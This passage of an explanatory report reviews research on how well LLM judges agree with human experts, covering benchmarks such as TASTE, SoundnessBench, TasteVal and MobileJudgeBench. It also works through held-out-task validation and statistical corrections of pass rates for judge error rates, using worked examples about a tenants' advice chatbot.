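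Unlike the models, the researchers had also discussed the proposals with one another. On pairs from different questions that met the same requirements for confidence and score gap, researchers agreed 59% of the time before discussion, close to Fable 5's score, and 79% after it. TASTE is therefore better evidence that models trail researchers who have discussed the proposals than that they trail a researcher working alone.

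### An instruction the judges ignored

Any user could test for one cause of the models' errors. The rubric given to both researchers and models covered the proposal itself, not how well it answered the research question. But when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on these pairs. Fable 5 went from 31% to 47%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 18 such pairs, but the remedy is to leave anything the judge shouldn't consider out of the prompt.

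Showing the judges examples of the researchers' scores and comments helped Kimi K3, which rose from 59% to 66%, but hurt Opus 5, which fell from 51% to 41%. The judges' explanations show models picking up crude rules from the examples, such as marking down any proposal that used a technique a particular researcher had disliked.

### Labels from conference reviewers

Recruiting experts for every label is expensive. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that cost in *SoundnessBench* by reusing peer reviews. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores, labelled those averaging at least 3 as sound and those averaging at most 2 as unsound, and dropped those in between. A model then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting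 the hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 12 times the number of pairs in TASTE, but the labels cover the narrower question of whether the experiments could test the hypothesis.

Ho and colleagues gave 12 models a standard prompt and a strict one, which told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column below averages the other two.

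| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 12, strict | 36.2% | 80.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 28.2% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 72.2% | 69.3% |

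With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. With the strict prompt, they rejected too many sound proposals instead, and the average model was no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The strict prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 much worse, so an instruction to "be strict" needs testing on each judge separately.

The reviewers had seen the results, which could have changed their view of the design. As a check, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models' rate of false approvals on these proposals was nearly the same with the researchers' labels (64.8%) as with the reviewers' (65.3%), which makes the finding that the models are lenient more convincing.

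The labels themselves did change. The rates that Ho and colleagues report for each model imply these counts:

| | Researchers: sound | Researchers: unsound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 |

The two sets of labels agree on 260 of 327 proposals, or 80%, with a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers rejected 42% of the proposals that reviewers had considered sound, even though the benchmark had excluded papers with middling scores or divided reviewers. Good results may have reassured the reviewers, or the full paper may have explained more. Labels from people who saw more than the judge does can therefore make the judge look worse, or better, than it is. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so we can't tell from this study how well a second researcher would have done.

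The judges did respond to the content. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much less sensitive to subtle flaws, which are the ones a user would want an expert for.

### Labels from experimental results

A third approach measures results instead of relying on opinions. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model decides which experiments to run on each of eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The first model can use those results to plan its next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). *TasteVal* then scores the final solution on hidden test data.

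The researchers recruited 24 experts to do the same work with the same assistant and budget, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. They compare speeds:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

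These results don't contradict TASTE, because the two benchmarks test different abilities. A model in TasteVal can try an idea, see the score and try another, whereas a judge of proposals gets one look and no feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below chance in Wang's rerun of TASTE, had taken first place on TasteVal. He adds that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with TasteVal and that leakage may have helped Astra's score. A user who wants a judge of proposals shouldn't choose one by its skill at running experiments.

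A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to judging. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and predicted the score each experiment would get. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. A test like this has known answers, so it doesn't need experts to agree, but it works only where results arrive quickly and a number captures what people care about. The tenants' service could record which tenants kept their homes, but that depends on the landlord and the court as well as the advice.

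### Splitting an expert judgment into smaller questions

Experts who disagree on an overall verdict may still agree on its parts. LLM judges have struggled with overall verdicts in specialist fields. In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared LLM judges with experts in dietetics and mental health, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. The judges and experts preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Those models are now old, but their task was also demanding, because an overall preference combines facts, safety, tone and much else.

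More recent benchmarks use narrower questions. *ProfBench*, from October 2025, contains more than 7,000 judgments by experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each on whether one response meets one criterion. *PLawBench*, from January 2026, uses detailed rubrics to grade practical legal work. A judge may be able to check whether a report "subtracts the company's debt from its valuation" without knowing how to value a company. But an expert had to know that the debt mattered to write that criterion, and some criteria still take expertise to check. Pan, Lin and colleagues also found in *RUBRICEVAL* that judges make many mistakes on narrow criteria.

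In TASTE, Baig and colleagues tested splitting by asking five models, in separate questions, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They then correlated the answers with the models' own overall preferences and with the researchers' labels.

| Attribute, as rated by the model | Correlation with the model's own preference | Correlation with the researchers' labels |
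|---|---:|---:|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

(The text of the paper puts both tractability correlations at roughly −0.2, but its chart gives the values above.)

The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' choices fairly well, but the models made almost no use of novelty in their own choices. They relied mostly on importance, and their ratings of importance predicted the researchers' choices poorly. Asking about each quality separately therefore produced useful information that the models' overall verdicts barely reflected. A user might get a better judge by combining the separate ratings with more weight on novelty, but would need to test the new weights on fresh pairs.

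Those weights would have to come from the researchers, and differences over how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty were among the most common causes of disagreement in their discussions. Splitting a judgment thus reduces the expertise needed for each verdict, but most of that expertise is then needed to write the rubric, because experts must choose the items, say what satisfies them and decide how much each one counts. This is still worthwhile when the rubric will be used for thousands of outputs, but not when every case needs its own.

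The service could ask its housing lawyers what the chatbot has to consider before recommending that a tenant challenge an eviction notice or negotiate: whether the notice has a legal defect, how large the arrears are, and whether the tenant has anywhere else to go. The judge could check whether the chatbot's answer deals with each of these. If the lawyers agree on the right course, the service can add it to the rubric. If they disagree, the judge should accept either recommendation, and the service should tell the tenant to speak to a lawyer.

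## Testing a judge on held-out tasks

The tenants' service can test its judge on its own chatbot's answers, but some people have to choose a judge before the target task exists. Suppose a national network of advice centres wants to recommend one judge to member centres that are still planning their chatbots. Those chatbots haven't written any answers to label, but the network can use labelled answers from centres that already have chatbots. It can choose a judge using all but one of those centres, then test that judge on the one it left out.

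### Leaving out one task at a time

The method is cross-validation with whole tasks in place of single items:

1. Collect labelled outputs from several tasks and list the candidate judges.
2. Set one task aside. Using only the others, choose the judge and its prompt, and do any training.
3. Run the chosen judge on the task set aside. Record its score and how far it falls short of the best candidate there.
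4. Repeat until every task has had its turn, and report the average and the worst result.
5. Choose the final judge using all the tasks.

Nothing from the held-out task may influence step 2. If someone reworded the prompt after reading answers from the immigration task, that task is no longer a fair test.

Suppose three judges have these balanced accuracies, in per cent, at four centres:

| Judge | Housing | Debt | Benefits | Immigration |
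|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 84 | 82 | 80 | 66 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 81 | 77 |
| C | 76 | 83 | 74 | 72 |

If the network set immigration aside, it would choose judge A, which averages 82% on the other three topics but scores 66% on immigration, 11 points behind B. If it set aside any other topic, it would choose B, which falls short of the best judge by 4 points on housing, 4 on debt and 0 on benefits. The average shortfall across the four topics is 4.75 points.

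The network would recommend B in the end, because B has the highest average over all four topics (79.25%). A fairer forecast for a new centre is the average score of the judges chosen without seeing the topic:

(80 + 79 + 81 + 66) / 4 = 76.5%

### What to leave out

The network should hold out whatever will be new at the next centre. If the topic will be new, it should hold out all the answers on one topic. If the centre will use a different model, it should hold out everything one model wrote. The same applies to a new language or criterion. Researchers often hold out a whole data source, meaning everything one team collected in one way. That changes the questions, raters and instructions together, which is realistic, but researchers then can't tell which change caused a bad result.

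If a new task will differ from earlier ones in two ways, the held-out tasks must differ in both ways from the tasks used to choose the judge. For example, a network expecting its first immigration chatbot in Polish would overestimate its judge's reliability if it held out only the Polish immigration answers and chose the judge using English immigration answers and Polish housing answers.

A random split tests the judge on the same kinds of answers it was developed on. If the network shuffled all its answers and kept a fifth for testing, immigration answers would appear in both parts. The test would help catch overfitting to particular answers, but it couldn't show how the judge does on a new topic.

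### Why three tasks are few, however many items they contain

Let τ be the standard deviation of a judge's true accuracy from task to task, p its typical accuracy, n the number of labelled items per task and T the number of tasks. The standard error of its average accuracy, as an estimate for tasks of this kind, is roughly:

√((τ² + p(1 − p)/n) / T)

Extra items shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 8 percentage points and p is 80%:

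| Tasks | Items per task | Total labels | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 3.7 points |

Adding three tasks with 100 labels each helps more than adding 2,700 labels to the original three. Published confidence intervals often come from resampling items within the tasks already tested, so they leave out the uncertainty about how the judge will perform on a new task.

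### Six sources of phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a thorough example of the method. Its dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 records of AI agents attempting tasks on an Android phone, such as creating a folder or finding the nearest car park. The tasks come from six existing benchmarks and cover 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

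Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. Some methods show the model only the last screenshot, while the simplest shows it up to 48 screenshots and the agent's actions. The judges' overall accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. They then chose the judge that was most accurate on five sources and tested it on the sixth.

| Source left out | Attempts | Judge chosen on the other five | Accuracy | Rank of 30 | Points behind best |
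|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPA-Bench | 220 | Simple method, GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 3 | 0.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 205 | SPA-Bench method, GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 9 | 4.5 |
| A3 | 154 | Simple method, GPT-5-mini | 85.7% | 4 | 2.6 |
| AndroidArena | 151 | Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 1 | 0.0 |
| B-MoCA | 123 | Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 5 | 1.6 |
| AndroidLab | 78 | Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 6 | 3.8 |

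The chosen judges averaged 90.6% accuracy on the sources left out, compared with about 84% for all 30 judges. On average, the chosen judge was 2.2 points behind the best one, a small loss given that the 30 judges differed by 15 to 23 points on any one source. This gap is probably an overestimate, because the top score among 30 judges on 78 or 150 attempts is partly due to luck.

The full rankings agreed less well. The rank correlation between one source and the other five combined ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, and Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. This level of agreement is acceptable for a user who needs only one good judge.

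Six results still leave a wide forecast for a seventh source. Their standard deviation is 3.0 points, and the multiplier for a 95% range from six observations is 2.57, so the range is roughly:

90.6 ± 2.57 × 3.0 × √(1 + 1/6), or 82% to 99%

That forecast applies only to a source much like these six. In all six, the judge decides whether an agent completed a phone task, the same four agents made the attempts, and the same pool of nine students labelled them.

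One judge in the study, WebJudge-7B, came from another setting. Its developers had fine-tuned it on agents that browse websites, and it was 76.3% accurate on the phone attempts, just below the worst of the 30 judges. The same judging procedure reached 87.6% with GPT-5-mini and prompts reworded for phones. WebJudge-7B is a much smaller model and kept its web prompts, so the change of domain may explain only part of its poor result.

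### Ranking and training phone agents

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more accurate judges are better at ranking systems. They counted each agent on each source as a separate system, ranked the 24 systems by success rate, and compared each judge's ranking with the human one. Across the 30 judges, accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how closely a judge's ranking matched the human ranking. Precision, the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, had a correlation of 0.00. A judge that ranks systems well can still get their success rates wrong. The SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people, but its success rates were off by 17 points on average. These correlations come from the same 931 attempts as the accuracies, so they are not a held-out test.

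For the training test, the researchers trained a phone agent in AndroidWorld by rewarding it whenever a judge declared an attempt successful.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of reward | Precision of reward | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

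More accurate rewards produced better agents, though the checker also scored the final results, which gave it an advantage. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's verdicts were more precise, and the agent trained on them did slightly better at its best point in training. By the end of training, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. With only three judges and one environment, this is weak evidence about which errors do the most harm.

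### Borrowing labels from other conversations

The network might also want to train something on the existing centres' labels, such as a formula that predicts a caseworker's grade from a judge's scores. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, tested this on three collections of role-played conversations between people at one German university: 57 consultations about a tick bite, 53 about vaccinating a baby, and 85 between trainee teachers and parents. An expert had given each student an overall rating from 1 to 5.

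Four small LLM judges read each transcript and scored qualities such as empathy, clarity and paraphrasing, many of which were based on the experts' questionnaires. The judges were not given any expert ratings. A regression model then learned to predict the overall rating from the judges' scores and some measures of voice, gaze and facial expression. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the experts' ratings.

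| Conversations predicted | Trained on the other two collections | Trained on the same collection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tick bite | 0.485 | 0.348 |
| Vaccination | 0.517 | 0.380 |
| Parents and teachers | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.420 |

Labels from elsewhere surprisingly beat local ones, but the safer conclusion is that, with so few sessions, they were about as good. The outside labels were more plentiful (110 to 142 sessions against 42 to 68), but when Hallmen and André matched the numbers, the average was still 0.506. The method of scoring accounts for more of the gap. The local predictions for each collection came from five models, each covering a fifth of the sessions, and mixing five models' predictions can make the ranking less accurate. When both were scored on the same fifths, the advantage of outside labels fell from 0.113 to 0.065, and it was only 0.006 when the regression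 used the judges' scores alone.

Training on a similar topic didn't seem to matter much. A model trained on the teachers' conversations predicted the tick-bite ratings as well as one trained on the vaccination consultations (0.488 and 0.485). The choice of qualities to score seemed to matter more. When one judge model scored the experts' qualities instead of generic ones, its correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, although the number of questions and the prompt length also changed.

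The 95% interval for the 0.113 advantage runs from 0.067 to 0.157, but it comes from resampling sessions within these three collections, so it doesn't account for how the advantage might differ in a fourth. The questionnaires also overlap in the techniques they cover, and each ends in an overall rating. The model is better at ranking sessions than at grading them. Its predictions varied less than half as much as the experts' ratings did, so a new centre couldn't apply a pass mark to them without labelling some of its own sessions.

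### Choosing different judges for different items

A user could pick judges to suit each item instead of using one judge for everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called Jury-on-Demand that does this. It uses features such as a text's length, complexity and subject to predict which of ten judges are likely to agree with people on that text. It then averages the top judges' scores, weighted by their predicted reliability.

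In the main experiments, Li and colleagues pooled several datasets and split them at random, so every dataset appeared in both the training and the test data. Jury-on-Demand had the highest average correlation with human ratings for all six combinations of task and criterion. For two of the six, they also left out one dataset at a time. The first four datasets below contain summaries graded on whether the source text supports them, and the last three contain answers based on retrieved documents, graded on relevance. The figures are Kendall's tau correlations. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows the judge with the best average on the remaining datasets.

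| Dataset left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge, with hindsight | Single judge chosen on the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 or 0.58 (tie) |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
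| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the fixed jury on six of the seven datasets and lost to it on SummEval. Li and colleagues reasonably describe this as partial generalization. Jury-on-Demand's leads over the best single judge are only 0.01 to 0.03 and could be due to chance. Its lead over a judge chosen without hindsight is larger, mainly because of TL;DR, a collection of summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been chosen for that dataset, and it did poorly. GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same average as Gemini on the other datasets but scored 0.41 on TL;DR. When two judges are nearly tied like this, a network could reasonably prefer the one with the better worst result, or use several judges.

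### Judges submitted before the labels exist

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, has turned the held-out test into a public competition. Each TREC track sets its own task, and Dietz, Farzi and colleagues point out in *TREC Auto-Judge* that each track had adopted a favourite LLM judge with little evidence that it was the best one. They proposed that teams submit judges to be run on new systems from several tracks before people have labelled any outputs, so that no model can have memorised the labels. The judge that agreed most with people, on average across tracks, would win.

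In a pilot on three 2025 tracks, *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM judges with a simple program that scores answers by keywords, search relevance and length. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the systems and the official one.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program without an LLM | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
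| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

The program came last on two tracks and first on DRAGUN, where systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Even there, the LLM judges did better on a measure that gives more weight to the top systems. Llama's small lead on RAGTIME may not mean much, because a related Llama model produced that track's official scores. Both models are also old. Still, someone who picked a judge based on RAG and RAGTIME would have had no sign that the ranking would change on DRAGUN.

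The 2026 TREC Auto-Judge competition used two host tracks and closed on 14 October. The comparison with human assessments was scheduled for after the TREC conference.

### Translation metrics in an unfamiliar field

Machine translation researchers met the same problem before LLM judges were common. Many of their automatic metrics, such as COMET, are language models fine-tuned on human ratings from WMT, an annual translation conference. WMT often reuses domains such as news from year to year, so its test texts resembled the metrics' training texts. Even so, in 2022 the organisers of its metrics task described such metrics as robust to different domains.

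In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 expert judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. A metric's raw correlation with human judgments isn't comparable between domains, because it also depends on how good and how varied the translations are, so they measured each metric's lead over simple word-matching measures such as BLEU. For metrics fine-tuned on human ratings, that lead was much smaller on biomedical texts than on WMT's usual texts, and sometimes negative. BERTScore, which uses the same underlying model as the fine-tuned metric COMET but no human ratings, had no such drop.

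COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts, so a drop in performance isn't always a reason to switch. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to COMET's training data raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain.

For the 2025 round, WMT chose harder texts and 16 language pairs, many of them new. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM judges were best at telling which translation system was better overall. On individual passages, three older measures that compare a translation with a human one (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) beat the trained metrics that had done well in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. Unfamiliar material may explain it, which would fit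 Zouhar and colleagues' findings, but the texts were also longer, and many of the metrics that lost didn't use the human translation. WMT (2026) released another test set in July 2026, which should help show whether the result was a fluke.

### New data and new criteria

Most of this evidence covers new data but not new criteria. MobileJudgeBench, the counselling study and Jury-on-Demand provide 16 held-out tests, and the results are fairly encouraging. But in all 16, the judge or the trained model had already been selected or fitted on much the same criterion. The shelf-life study of fine-tuned judges also kept its criterion fixed.

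There is much less evidence on new criteria. RewardAnything drew its test principles from the same collection as its training principles. The TREC pilot changed both the task and the criterion, as does any comparison of judge rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because people had graded SummEval's news summaries on more than one quality. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with human grades was 0.69 for completeness but 0.02 for whether the source supported the summary. GPT-OSS-20B's was −0.02 for completeness and 0.64 for source support. Anyone who chose between these two judges using one criterion would have picked the worse judge for the other. The figures may come from different samples of the summaries, and a near-zero correlation from a capable model could be due to a fault in the set-up. The data also mattered, since GPT-OSS-20B's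 correlation for completeness reached 0.62 on another dataset.

The network could run a cleaner test with little extra work. Caseworkers who have already read an answer can grade it on several criteria, such as the next step, the deadline, the legal rights it mentions and whether a tenant with limited English could follow it. The network could then choose a judge using all but one criterion and test it on the one left out. It should leave out closely related criteria together, because choosing a judge for how well it checks deadlines in housing answers largely selects for checking deadlines in debt answers too.

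## Carrying a judge's error rates and calibration to a new setting

A user who has measured a judge's error rates against human labels can correct any pass rate calculated from the judge's verdicts. Reusing that correction for another chatbot, topic or language avoids collecting new labels, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates there.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

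The judged pass rate counts the good answers that the judge passes and the bad ones it lets through. If θ is the true share of good answers:

judged pass rate = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Here TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* solves this for θ:

θ = (judged pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. The tenants' judge has a TPR of 94% and a TNR of 40%, and it passed 85.5% of the answers, so:

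θ = (0.855 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.34 = 75%

This matches the caseworkers' count, as it must, because the error rates came from the same 200 answers. The formula is more useful for answers that nobody has labelled. Suppose the service releases a new version of its chatbot, and the judge passes 1,780 of the first 2,000 answers, or 89%. If the error rates hold, the true pass rate is:

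θ = (0.89 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.34 = 0.29 / 0.34 ≈ 85%

That estimate is quite uncertain. Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error, before some small-sample adjustments, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

where p is the judged pass rate on n new answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers used to measure the error rates. With 150 good and 50 bad answers, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 97%. The denominator does most of the damage, because dividing by 0.34 nearly triples every error above it.

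If the caseworkers labelled 200 of the new answers instead and ignored the judge, the standard error would be only 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that for a corrected judge with equal TPR and TNR to beat this simpler approach, both rates must be at least about 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. With a weaker judge, the main reason to use the correction is that the service can reuse its old labels.

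### An apparent gain that hides a loss

Reusing the labels is safe if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good or bad. The correction then still works if the new chatbot has a different share of good answers, because the TPR is measured only on good answers and the TNR only on bad ones. But the verdict can also depend on the type of fault. In the planted-fault test, the tenants' judge caught more missing deadlines than wrong ones. If the new chatbot always gives a deadline but often gets it wrong, the TNR could fall.

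The table shows what a judged pass rate of 89% would mean at different TNRs, with the TPR still at 94%.

| TNR on the new chatbot's answers | True pass rate |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 89% |
| 40% | 85% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 26% | 75% |
| 20% | 64% |

If the TNR has fallen to 20%, the true pass rate is about 64%. The judged rate would then have risen by 3.5 points even though the true rate fell by 11. The new version is better than the old one only if the TNR is above 26%, a threshold only 2 points below the bottom of the old chatbot's interval (28%).

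Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the error that results from reusing old rates:

error = (θ(TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − θ)(TNR_old − TNR_new)) / (TPR_old + TNR_old − 1)

In the example, this is 0.357 × 0.20 / 0.34, or 21 points, which is the difference between 85% and 64%.

Error rates can change a lot between AI agents, because some agents take many more steps than others. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on records of agents using websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents left errors ranging from +10 to −19 points. (Long records may differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause.)

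One response is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of record. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's records belonged to a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. Even with 4,800 labels, the estimated success rate was off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own records cut the error to about 2 points.

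When the old labels don't cover part of the new setting, the user can report a range of success rates. In one example, a fifth of the records were of a kind with no usable labels, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%, depending on how many of those records were successes.

### Sharing error rates between two models

Using one set of judge error rates to compare two models is especially risky. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by having Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge MMLU-Pro answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

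He compared the correction with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on the model under evaluation and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = share of good outputs in the labelled sample + λ × (judged pass rate on all outputs − judged pass rate on the labelled sample)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is 0 and the estimate is the share of good outputs among those that people labeled.

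The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

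In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The raw verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, but by less, so the correction increased the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead.

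Youden's J, calculated as TPR + TNR − 1, shows the cause. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology answers, the two judges had J values of 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one is only weak reassurance that sharing is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a confident but false lead for Qwen. Calculating J for each model also requires labels on each model's outputs, which removes much of the labelling effort that sharing would save.

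### Putting bounds on the error rates

A user with only a few labels on the new system can also limit the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge verdicts on the same system. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make all these data most probable, keeping each error rate within bounds calculated from the human labels.

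On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Setting separate bounds for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues show that the bounds can also introduce bias if they fix the error rates at wrong values, and that this bias remains however much data the user collects. When failures are rare, misestimating how often the judge fails good outputs does the most harm, because most outputs are good.

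The method doesn't solve the problem for the tenants' service, because its bounds come from labels on the system being evaluated. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work. If the service reused its old TNR interval of 28% to 54%, and the judge's TNR on the new chatbot was 20%, the bounds would exclude the true value.

### Turning scores into probabilities

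Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 that is supposed to be the probability that an answer is good. These scores are often overconfident, and calibration tries to fix them with a formula fitted to labelled data. Two common formulas are easiest to understand in terms of odds, which are s / (1 − s) for a score s:

Temperature scaling: new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Platt scaling: new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a

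A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the odds to 3, a probability of 0.75. Platt scaling with a = ½ and e^b = ⅓ changes them to 1, a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.5, while Platt scaling can raise or lower every score. This lets Platt scaling fit the labelled data more closely, but its fit may depend on how common good answers were in those data, and that proportion may differ in a new setting. Neither method changes the order of the scores if a is positive, so calibration can't correct a judge that ranks bad answers above good ones.

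Calibration can also combine several judges. Li (2026, *Calibrate, Don't Curate*) found on four benchmarks that a calibrated panel of all available judges gave better probabilities than one limited to the three or five most accurate. But the calibration and test data were random halves of the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the fitted panel would work on a new task.

### Why unlabelled answers can't guarantee calibration

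Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied whether a calibration fitted on one task works on another. They first considered a common warning sign, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the two tasks in the share of answers that are correct. A simple example shows that this gap can't settle the question. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75:

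| Task | Correct among answers scored 0.25 | Correct among answers scored 0.75 | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source task | 25% | 75% | 50% |
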